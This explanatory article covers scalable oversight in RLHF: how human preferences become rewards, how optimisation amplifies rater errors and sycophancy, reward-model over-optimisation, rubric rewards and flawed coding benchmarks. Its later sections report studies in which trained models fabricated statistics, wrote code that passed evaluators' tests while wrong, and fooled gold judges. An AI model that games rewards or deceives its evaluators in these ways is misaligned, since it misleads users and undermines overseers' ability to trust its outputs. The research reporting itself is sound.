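# Scalable oversight when reward models depend on human judgement

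## How human judgement becomes a reward

Scalable oversight is the problem of reliably supervising AI systems when the supervisors lack the time, information or skill to check the systems' outputs. It matters because developers train many AI systems to earn human approval. Usually, people compare some of a model's outputs, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. Developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

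RLHF exists because nobody can write a formula for a helpful reply or a good summary, but most readers can say which of two replies they prefer. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) traces the standard method to work by Paul Christiano and colleagues in 2017. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes it as one part of a longer training sequence. Developers also fine-tune models on example responses, and they use reinforcement learning with "verifiable rewards" on tasks where a program can check the answer. Human judgement matters most on tasks where no such program exists.

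### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They give it a prompt and sample two or more responses. A rater, often a paid contractor, reads the responses and records which is better. Developers repeat this for many prompts to build a data set of comparisons.

The next step turns the comparisons into numbers. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, which gives every response a score r and ties the scores to the raters' choices by one rule:

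P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that leads by one point wins 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by two points wins 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding five to every score doesn't change these percentages. A response's lead equals the natural logarithm of its odds of winning, ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is its probability of winning. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, as described in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024). In practice, a neural network computes the score from the text, so it can also score responses that no rater has read. This is necessary because training needs far more scores than people could supply.

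In the last step the developers adjust the language model, now called the policy, so that its responses earn higher scores. They also charge a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the reference. Without the penalty, as Casper and colleagues report, language models often learn to produce nonsensical text. The standard penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference. Training therefore aims to maximise

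expected reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

where β sets the price of departure. This problem has an exact solution, which *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) gives in the following form for each possible response y:

policy(y) = reference(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the formula shows which way training shifts the probabilities.

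### A worked example

Suppose a question has a right answer and a plausible wrong one, and raters prefer the wrong one 70% of the time. The fitted reward is then higher for the wrong answer by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. If β = 0.1 and the starting model gives both answers equally often, the wrong answer at the optimum is exp(0.847 / 0.1), or about 4,800, times as probable as the right one. The raters' 70% error rate has become an error rate of nearly 100% in the model.

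The jump comes from combining the two formulas. The reward difference is the logarithm of the raters' odds, and the optimum divides it by β before exponentiating, so the policy's odds equal the reference's odds multiplied by the raters' odds to the power 1/β. At β = 1 the policy would reproduce the raters' 70%, but at β = 0.1 the raters' odds are raised to the tenth power. A better starting model gives limited protection. If the reference gave the wrong answer only 1% of the time, the optimal policy's odds of giving it at β = 0.1 would still be about 48 to 1.

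The same arithmetic can also amplify a preference for the right answer. If raters prefer the right answer only 60% of the time, the reward difference is ln(3/2), about 0.41, and the optimum favours the right answer by about 58 to 1. Raters need not be good judges, so long as they are right more often than wrong on the question at hand. This partly explains how RLHF can work with raters who often disagree. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77% from three well-known projects, between annotators or between annotators and researchers. Such figures are scarce. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers that found no agreement statistics in most methodology sections. Agreement is also a poor guide to correctness, because raters can agree on the same mistake.

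Comparisons also don't record how much better one option is. Casper and colleagues give an example in which raters always recognise that action A is worth 1. They recognise that action B is worth 10 in 40% of cases, but overlook its merit in the other 60% and value it at 0. Even with these oversights, the raters' values for B average 4, compared with 1 for A, yet A wins 60% of the comparisons. With β = 0.1, the optimum would favour A by the same 58 to 1.

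### Random error and shared error

A tired rater who misclicks adds random error. Suppose careful raters would choose the right answer 90% of the time, and chance then flips a quarter of all labels. The right answer still wins 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of comparisons, so the 4,800 to 1 ratio now favours it. Random flips shrink the reward difference, but they cannot reverse its sign unless they affect more than half the labels. Collecting more labels makes it less likely that the wrong answer wins by chance. With raters who are right 60% of the time, the right answer loses a vote of ten about one time in six and a vote of a thousand almost never.

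Experiments support this. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that reward models trained with a quarter of their labels replaced by random ones were 80% accurate on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better response higher. With half the labels replaced, accuracy was 76%, and it fell to 53%, roughly chance, only when every label was random. Accuracy dropped more on the harder chat questions and the reasoning questions than on the rest, so the models tolerate noise least where good labels are hardest to get. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) also reports that performance held steady under random label flips up to a threshold, while the models' predicted probabilities drifted towards one half, as the formula implies.

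Collecting more labels does not remove an error that raters share. In the 70% example, a hundred comparisons estimate the reward difference of 0.85 with a standard error of about 0.22. Ten thousand comparisons cut the standard error to about 0.02, but the estimate stays centred on the wrong value. More generally, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) states that rater effects average out if they are independent and centred on a stable preference, while a persistent shift in one direction remains after aggregation even when the raters err independently. The paper proposes an audit for a shift caused by stress during annotation, but that shift is so far a hypothesis.

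The evidence is firmer for sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that optimisation makes a behaviour more frequent exactly when the behaviour is positively correlated, across the starting model's responses, with the exponential reward weight exp(r/β) in the formula above. Their analysis assumes unlimited comparison data, so a shortage of labels cannot explain the increase. They then added a false suggestion from the user to factual questions and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

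The researchers had instructed the model to agree or to correct in those responses, but the scores also predicted what happened with ordinary ones. When the researchers sampled several responses and kept the highest-scoring one, sampling more responses increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others, which were the majority. Shapira and colleagues add that optimisation has little sycophancy to amplify if the starting model already strongly favours the correct answer. How strongly it must do so depends on β. In the 70% example with β = 0.1, the right answer stays ahead only if the starting model gives the wrong answer less than about once in 4,800 times.

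Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, argues that comparisons alone cannot in general reveal where raters go wrong. Raters may split evenly because two responses are about equally good, or because one is much better in a way that takes effort to see. A Bradley-Terry fit treats both cases as a small reward difference. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice equal a default tendency plus the product of the rater's attention and the true difference in value. A systematic default, such as a liking for familiar formats, can pass directly into the fitted reward. Xing proves that choices alone are not enough to separate value, attention and default.

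Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority is correct on every comparison. In Xing's example, response A is better than B, and B is better than C. Raters clearly see that B is better than C but barely see that A is, so the fitted model ranks B above A. The number of labels needed to tell which of two responses is better also grows with the inverse square of attention. Halving attention quadruples the number, and with zero attention no number is enough. Collecting more labels of the same kind is therefore the wrong solution where raters share an error. According to Xing, an oversight method is useful to the extent that it raises attention on the comparisons that matter.

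### The copying gap and the judgement gap

An output's score can differ from the truth because of two separate failures. One is the copying gap, the difference between the reward model's scores and what the human evaluators would say. It arises because the reward model learns from a finite sample of judgements and must generalise to new outputs, which it can do badly even when every label is correct. Developers can narrow the gap by collecting more comparisons, including new ones on the policy's current outputs. If they train hard against the reward model while the gap remains, scores can rise as quality falls, which is called over-optimisation.

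The judgement gap is the difference between what evaluators believe about an output and what is true of it. Lang and Forré (2025) express this gap mathematically in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. An evaluator attaches a value to each feature they care about in an AI system's behaviour, such as the correctness of a proof. The true worth of the behaviour is the sum of these values, each weighted by how far the feature is present. The evaluator's feedback sums the same values, but weights each by how far the evaluator *believes* the feature to be present. Someone who wants only correct proofs will therefore still reward a false one that looks correct.

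Closing the copying gap does not reduce the judgement gap, because the reward model copies the evaluators' opinion. In the 70% example the copy is perfect, since 0.85 is exactly what the raters' choices imply. The whole 4,800-to-1 preference for the wrong answer therefore comes from the judgement gap. The usual test of a reward model, in which developers train a policy on it and have people evaluate the results, would miss this gap. Casper and colleagues point out that the test and the training both rely on human approval, so they fail together. Measuring the judgement gap requires ground truth, meaning correct answers known independently of the supervision being tested. The gap can widen during training if the policy becomes more convincing without becoming more correct, and it also arises wherever evaluators see only part of what a system did.

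### The oversight problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced the name "scalable oversight" for one of its five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. In the paper's version of the problem, the designer knows the correct objective, or at least can evaluate it, but lacks the resources to do so often. For a robot that cleans an office, the real objective might be how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody can spend hours on every training example, so training relies on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office or whether any dirt is visible. A robot can satisfy both by hiding the mess under the rug.

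Amodei and colleagues proposed studying the problem as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the system sees its true reward only a small fraction of the time. It must learn which easily observed signals predict that reward and under what conditions. They expected rare but reliable checks to discourage concealment, since hiding a mess would break the link between the user's reaction and the real reward. They also suggested giving the system noisy hints or aggregate information about its decisions. Another proposal was a hierarchy in which a top-level agent delegates to sub-agents and rewards them for finishing their parts.

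All this assumes that somebody can evaluate the output correctly, even if doing so is expensive. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) restated the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. An unaided person might then study an output for as long as they liked and still get it wrong, whereas in the 2016 version enough money closes the judgement gap for any single output. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes both definitions and states that there is no documented case of frontier AI laboratories using scalable oversight protocols in production, though they may do so without publishing it.

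### Tractable and fundamental limits

Casper and colleagues sorted the known problems of RLHF into two groups, which helps show how much of the judgement gap better practice could remove. They call a problem tractable if improved methods could address it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. The ten problems they list under human feedback divide as follows.

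| Problem with human feedback | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding representative raters and getting good feedback from them | Tractable | Better selection and training |
| Raters with harmful biases or opinions | Tractable | Better selection and training |
| Raters who poison the data | Tractable | Better selection and quality checks |
| Simple mistakes from limited time, attention or care | Tractable | Better working conditions and quality checks |
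| Raters who see only part of the situation | Tractable | Developers can show them all that the policy observes |
| Biases from the way developers collect data | Tractable | Better curation |
| Raters cannot evaluate difficult tasks well | Fundamental | Human cognitive capacity is limited |
| Raters can be misled | Fundamental | People stay fallible, above all under pressure from a policy in training |
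| Cost against quality of feedback | Fundamental | Varied, high-quality examples take more effort |
| Richness against efficiency of feedback | Fundamental | Richer annotations take more effort |

Casper and colleagues call the distinction between tractable and fundamental problems soft, and two of the problems they list as tractable are less clearly so. The first is simple mistakes, which they note can be correlated across annotators, for instance when raters told to pick text that meets certain constraints come to prefer evasive answers. Collecting more labels will not remove correlated mistakes. The second is that raters may see only part of the relevant information. Developers can show them everything the policy observes, but Casper and colleagues acknowledge that raters with limited time and attention can still miss just as much. The longer the output, the more this problem resembles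 the fundamental one of tasks too hard to evaluate.

Work since 2023 has looked for ways to correct human judgement after the fact. Lang and Forré propose modelling what evaluators believe. If a rater praises a false proof while believing it is correct, and the developers know this, they can treat the praise as a reward for correct proofs in general, so even mistaken feedback would be informative. But it is difficult to find out what a rater believes. Lang and Forré accept that an exact model is unrealistic and show that a looser one can suffice under certain conditions. They suggest building it from a large pretrained model, a proposal they describe as preliminary.

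Shapira and colleagues correct the reward directly by subtracting a penalty when a response agrees with a user's false belief. They prove that a penalty of the right size stops optimisation from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained policy as little as possible. The correction needs a reliable detector of agreement, and they warn that a policy may learn to exploit the detector's errors. It also applies only when the user's belief is false, so somebody has to know which beliefs are false. Reference answers provide this information for trivia questions. For a question that no evaluator can check, the correction requires the same judgement that was missing from the comparisons.

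## Scores that rise while quality falls

Training a policy against an imperfect reward model usually improves its responses at first, but over-optimisation later makes them worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the point at which the decline begins and what shifts that point.

### A large model in place of the raters

Measuring over-optimisation with human raters takes many new judgements for every point on the curve. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, replaced the raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network, a rough measure of its size). They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. They compared 100,000 pairs of responses, each pair answering the same prompt, and recorded the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They set a tenth of these comparisons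 aside for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Each small model is a proxy for the gold model, just as an ordinary reward model is a proxy for its human raters.

The researchers then optimised against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. This leaves the policy unchanged, but the distribution of selected responses has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n from the policy's original distribution. In reinforcement learning, the researchers train the policy to raise its proxy score. They scored the results of both methods with the proxy and the gold model.

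### The shape of the decline

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and set the starting model's average gold score to zero. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score R follows these formulas:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much optimisation helps and β how quickly the benefit wears away. Both depend on the proxy and on the method.

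With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n sampling, the true reward is d(1 − 0.2d), which peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and returns to zero at d = 5. The divergence formula gives the amount of sampling needed to reach each distance.

| Responses sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
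| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.00 | 0 |

With these values, most of the gain comes from the first hundred samples, and no developer would sample enough to lose the whole gain. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions then matched a run that went up to n = 60,000.

The reinforcement learning curve declines more gently, reaching zero at e (about 2.7) times the distance of its peak, compared with twice the distance for best-of-n. But a long reinforcement learning run can reach distances that best-of-n sampling cannot, because without a KL penalty its divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while the divergence in best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n.

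Gao and colleagues think the fall in true score comes mainly from responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after extra length stops helping. Random error in the proxy does not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score equals the true score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and equally variable. Each extra point of proxy score then corresponds to half a point of true score on average, so the true score rises more slowly than the proxy score but does not drop.

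The KL penalty is the usual safeguard against such drift, but in these experiments it worked much like stopping training early. A larger penalty made the gold score level off sooner but did not change the score at any given KL distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Larger proxies could withstand more optimisation. With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, β changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with proxy size. For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted every proxy size, so a larger proxy helped only by lowering β. In the best-of-n example, halving β to 0.1 would double both the distance to the peak and its height.

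More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Proxies trained on fewer did little better than chance, whatever their size. Training on the same comparisons four times left the gold score unchanged, while training on four times as many new comparisons raised it substantially. Policy size mattered less than the researchers expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the smaller one because it started with a higher gold score, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence.

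Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, based on a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In its theory, the best attainable improvement grows with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. This is because M comparisons carry information about at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M draws from a bell curve improves only at that rate. If the improvement were exactly proportional to this quantity, increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million would raise it by 41%.

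The measured peaks fit the square-root-of-log curve closely, and a straight line in M fits far worse. A plain logarithm fits about as well for the smallest proxy, so the evidence for steeply diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. The theory implies that developers should let the KL divergence grow no faster than log M, since faster growth risks over-optimisation. Aouad and colleagues tested these claims by selecting and reweighting sampled responses, and they leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

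Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms adjust the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the measure of true quality. Correcting for response length did not reduce the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

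### The error a gold model cannot show

In all these experiments the gold model's labels are correct by definition, so the results show only how closely the proxy copies the gold model. If the gold model gave higher scores to confident mistakes, a proxy that reproduced those scores perfectly would count as a complete success.

The main limitation Gao and colleagues name is a second source of over-optimisation, the mismatch between labels and what people actually want, such as when labellers choose options that only appear to match their intent. A gold curve therefore peaks where the policy best satisfies its labeller, whose judgements may be wrong. They add that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

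### Ensembles and fresh labels

One remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores, since a response that exploits a flaw in one may score badly with another. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared three ways of combining them: averaging, taking the lowest score, and penalising disagreement. With best-of-n sampling, all three improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over single reward models, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Averaging failed to eliminate over-optimisation when the labels were noisy, but the other two methods eliminated it with or without noise. With reinforcement learning, those two methods reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it.

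An ensemble of reward models helps only where its members make different mistakes. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), ensembles with separately pretrained members resist reward hacking better than ensembles whose members share a pretrained model and differ only in fine-tuning. Even the more varied ensembles did not eliminate it, because all the members shared some failures. Reward models that learn from the same raters can all learn those raters' mistakes. Disagreement within an ensemble is also a weak guide to which new examples to label. The paper cites a 2022 experiment in which choosing examples by disagreement did no better than choosing them at random.

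Collecting fresh labels during training attacks the drift more directly. The developer trains the policy for a while, gathers comparisons on its new responses, trains a new reward model and continues. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula predicts if a run of total length d consists of k equal rounds and α and β stay constant. Each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the sum exceeds the score of a single long run by

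βd log k

With α = 1, β = 0.2 and d = 10, one long run would gain about 5.4 and four rounds about 8.2. This prediction rests on simplifying assumptions and cannot hold for an unlimited number of rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies the repeated cycle directly, but its labels also come from a large gold model, so it can only show whether refreshed reward models copy that model better. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) calls fresh human feedback the standard remedy for over-optimisation, but describes it as slow and expensive, and each round with real raters would add to the time and expense.

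### Written principles

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) treats user ratings, benchmark scores and unit tests as proxies for what people care about. If human ratings are the weak point, developers could train on another signal, but they would still need to ask where its standard of quality comes from.

The best-known early attempt is Constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. They gave a language model a short list of principles. In the first stage, the model used a principle to criticise and rewrite its own responses, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the rewritten versions. In the second stage, an AI judge read pairs of responses and chose the one that better fitted a principle. These choices replaced human comparisons of harmlessness in the reward model's training data.

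People still wrote the principles and compared responses for helpfulness, and the procedure started from a model already trained on human feedback. Written principles also do not settle individual cases. A judge told to prefer the less harmful response must still work out which response that is, and optimisation will amplify an AI judge's consistent mistakes just as it amplifies a human rater's.

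### Rubrics

A rubric breaks the judgement into a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. An AI judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. If three criteria carry weights of 5, 3 and 2, a response that meets the first and the last earns 0.7. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports that training on these scores, rather than on an AI judge's overall ratings, gave relative improvements of up to 31% on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. *Chasing the Tail* reports that rubric rewards substantially reduce over-optimisation.

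Rubric-based training still depends on human judgement to set the criteria. Scale AI, a data company whose researchers helped develop the method, says that rubric quality is paramount and expert human insight is crucial. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic graders, illustrates the effect of rubric quality: policies trained on rubrics written without reference answers scored 32.0 on HealthBench, compared with 35.9 for rubrics written with them.

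The judge also makes errors, mostly by accepting too much. In one case the review cites, a weak judge wrongly accepted 19.8% of science criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%, measured against a panel of leading AI models. On medical criteria the rates were 10.3% and 6.8%. As training went on under the weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that it had credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend. Yet when other judges compared responses without the rubric, they preferred the original, untrained model to the one trained under the strong judge on 78.4% of prompts. The strong judge had applied the criteria well, but the criteria left out much of what makes an answer good. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) likewise traces the failure to errors by the judge and limits of the rubric.

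These results also matter when developers choose a grader, because the most accurate one on a benchmark may not train the best policy. *Checking the Checkers* cites a checklist judge that was less accurate on RewardBench than specialised reward models but trained better policies. A benchmark uses a fixed set of responses, whereas training pushes the policy towards responses that the grader overrates, so a few exploitable errors can matter more than many harmless ones. Accuracy may still be useful for comparing graders of the same kind. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxy reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons withstood optimisation about equally well, whether their accuracy came from a larger model or more data.

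### Rubric dropout

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applied Gao's design to rubrics and tested an inexpensive fix. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research site, published a post on the work on 10 September 2026. The researchers trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o mini supplying the reward. Every 20 steps, the model being trained answered held-out questions, and both GPT-4o mini and a stronger gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers. The researchers did not use the gold judge for training because it costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini. The medical test used 1,000 prompts with rubrics written by physicians, and the science test used 368 research questions.

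For the 8-billion-parameter model on medicine, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On science, the gold score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. Late in training, the responses consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

Yang and colleagues attribute this to rubrics that stay the same throughout training. Many criteria are generic, such as "well-organized", so a policy that learns a shortcut for satisfying one can earn the reward on every prompt at every step. Rubric dropout removes a random share of the criteria at each step, always keeping at least three, and computes the reward from the rest. All responses to the same prompt are scored on the same criteria because the training algorithm compares them. A shortcut then earns reward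 only at steps that include the criterion it exploits. The judge still grades the full rubric in a single call, so dropout requires no extra grading.

The following table gives the average gold score, in per cent, between steps 400 and 600.

| Model and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
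| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. The 8-billion-parameter model still lost 16.4 points on science with half the criteria dropped. Peak scores were similar with and without dropout. In the medical runs, dropping 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

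Nearly every figure in the table comes from a single training run. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter model on medicine with half the criteria dropped. A second run of that setting scored 23.1 instead of 26.2, which is no better than training without dropout. The medical gains are therefore too small to rely on, but the largest model's gains of six to seven points on science are harder to attribute to chance. A variant that drops similar criteria together scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the comparisons the paper reports. The largest difference comes from the same unstable setting, where ordinary dropout scored higher in an earlier pair of runs.

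The gold judge is also a model and may be biased. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias could not make its scores fall while the training judge's scores rose, but a bias that changes with the policy could distort the comparison. *Checking the Checkers* describes a case where this kind of check failed. Policies trained against judges that reason before scoring learned to produce outputs that fooled the gold judge as well, and reached an 89.6% win rate on a creative writing benchmark.

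### Automatic tests

Checking only the answer can reward bad work, even when the correct answer is known. This matters because tests, which a program either passes or fails, seem to be the best way to avoid relying on human opinion. In *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Yuan, Mang and colleagues found many mathematical solutions that reached the right answer by unsound reasoning, including abrupt jumps to a result with no valid derivation. They needed human verification to sort these failures into types.

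Somebody has to write the tests that check software. The benchmark SWE-bench Pro takes its tasks from the history of real software projects. A model must add a feature so that the program passes new tests without breaking what already worked. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

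OpenAI began with an automated filter that examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents with access to the code then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This process marked 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed every flagged task, and by their judgements 249 were broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. Neither count includes broken tasks that the filter missed.

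Some tests required implementation details that the instructions never mentioned, so they rejected working programs. Other tasks left out requirements that the hidden tests enforced, or gave misleading instructions. Low-coverage tests checked so little of the requested feature that incomplete work could pass. Even on the lower count of faulty tasks, only 72.6% of the tasks are sound, so a model with a pass rate of 80.3% must have passed some faulty ones.

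OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of the problems that models often failed, about 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but that benchmark had similar flaws, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation months later. Scale Labs released a second version of SWE-bench Pro on 22 September 2026, which it describes as cleaner and harder to game.

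Both audits concern benchmarks, and neither measured what happens when developers train on faulty tests. The effect would depend on the kind of fault. An overly strict test withholds reward from good work, which wastes effort and may teach a model to guess at hidden requirements. A low-coverage test rewards unfinished work, and a policy that learns to exploit this can collect the reward repeatedly. The engineers and the agents disagreed most about low coverage, which the engineers identified as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agent review.

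## Training that made wrong answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes a policy's mistakes harder for people to spot, which the gold-model experiments could not show. The study used 45 paid evaluators and two tasks with known answers. Evaluators approved more of the models' outputs after RLHF, but the share of outputs that were correct hardly rose.

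Wen and colleagues distinguish between the score used in training, the approval of an evaluator with limited time, and correctness. The copying gap is the difference between score and approval, and the judgement gap is the difference between approval and correctness. They argue that exploiting the copying gap does less harm, because people can see that the outputs are bad and reject them. The policy is trained only on the score, without feedback from the evaluators, so it was an open question whether outputs that exploit the score would also mislead the evaluators.

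### Two tasks with known answers

QuALITY is a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Groups of three to five people had determined the correct answers without a time limit. Wen and colleagues kept two of the four answer options, the correct one and the wrong one with the most votes. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, had to pick an answer and write an argument for it.

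The researchers trained this policy separately against two reward models. The task-specific one had learned from 8,525 human evaluations of answers and arguments from an earlier debate experiment. The general one had learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two models and vote for the better response.

APPS is a set of programming problems, each with 34 unit tests on average, and a program counts as correct only if it passes them all. The researchers had too few human evaluations to train a reward model, so they built a substitute. In a pilot study, evaluators had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own, so the substitute rewarded any program that passed the two easiest APPS tests for its problem. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between evaluators and 0.49 between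 the verdicts and true correctness.

For QuALITY, 35 experienced readers had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. For APPS, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run tests. The evaluators did not know whether the model produced an output before or after RLHF, and none saw the same question twice. They stated their confidence that the output was correct, and anything above 50% counted as approval. They earned more money for correct verdicts.

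### What changed after training

The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

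Wen and colleagues report that false positives rose by 24.1% on QuALITY, with the task-specific reward, and by 18.3% on APPS, both measured in percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators accepted about 60% more wrong outputs in both cases. Their verdicts on QuALITY with the task-specific reward ended up less accurate than a coin toss.

The researchers calculated false positives only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 for each comparison. A change in which questions it got wrong therefore cannot explain the increase. A few gullible evaluators cannot explain it either, since the error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward. The programming result is the least certain statistically, with only ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049. Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation. The readers used their full three minutes in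 both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies with a reward for true correctness. The outputs became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the flawed rewards. The effect therefore depends on what the reward measures and isn't explained by reinforcement learning alone.

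### How the outputs misled people

On QuALITY, the model invented evidence both before and after training. Its early inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer, but they became more persuasive after training. For one question about open-access publishing, the trained model supported the wrong answer with made-up statistics, which an evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing. The model also quoted real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even evaluators who checked the quotations.

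The arguments also became more coherent. Before training, an argument might support one option at the start and the other by the end, and evaluators noticed. After training, arguments for wrong answers supported the same option throughout, and their errors of cause and effect were subtler.

On APPS, wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while wrong programs from the initial model typically failed the first one. In one example, the evaluator found the bug in the initial model's program, which passed 58.3% of the full APPS tests, but missed the bugs in the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8%. The training reward imitated the evaluators' habit of trying a few easy cases, so a policy that had learned to pass easy cases was likely to pass the evaluators' low-coverage tests.

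The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (short, named pieces of code that each do one job) and more tangled control flow. Evaluators who could not follow the logic relied on their tests instead. Many also began by looking for code that would crash on unusual inputs, such as a line that reads past the end of a list, but the trained model's programs contained fewer of these easily spotted errors.

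### The missing passages

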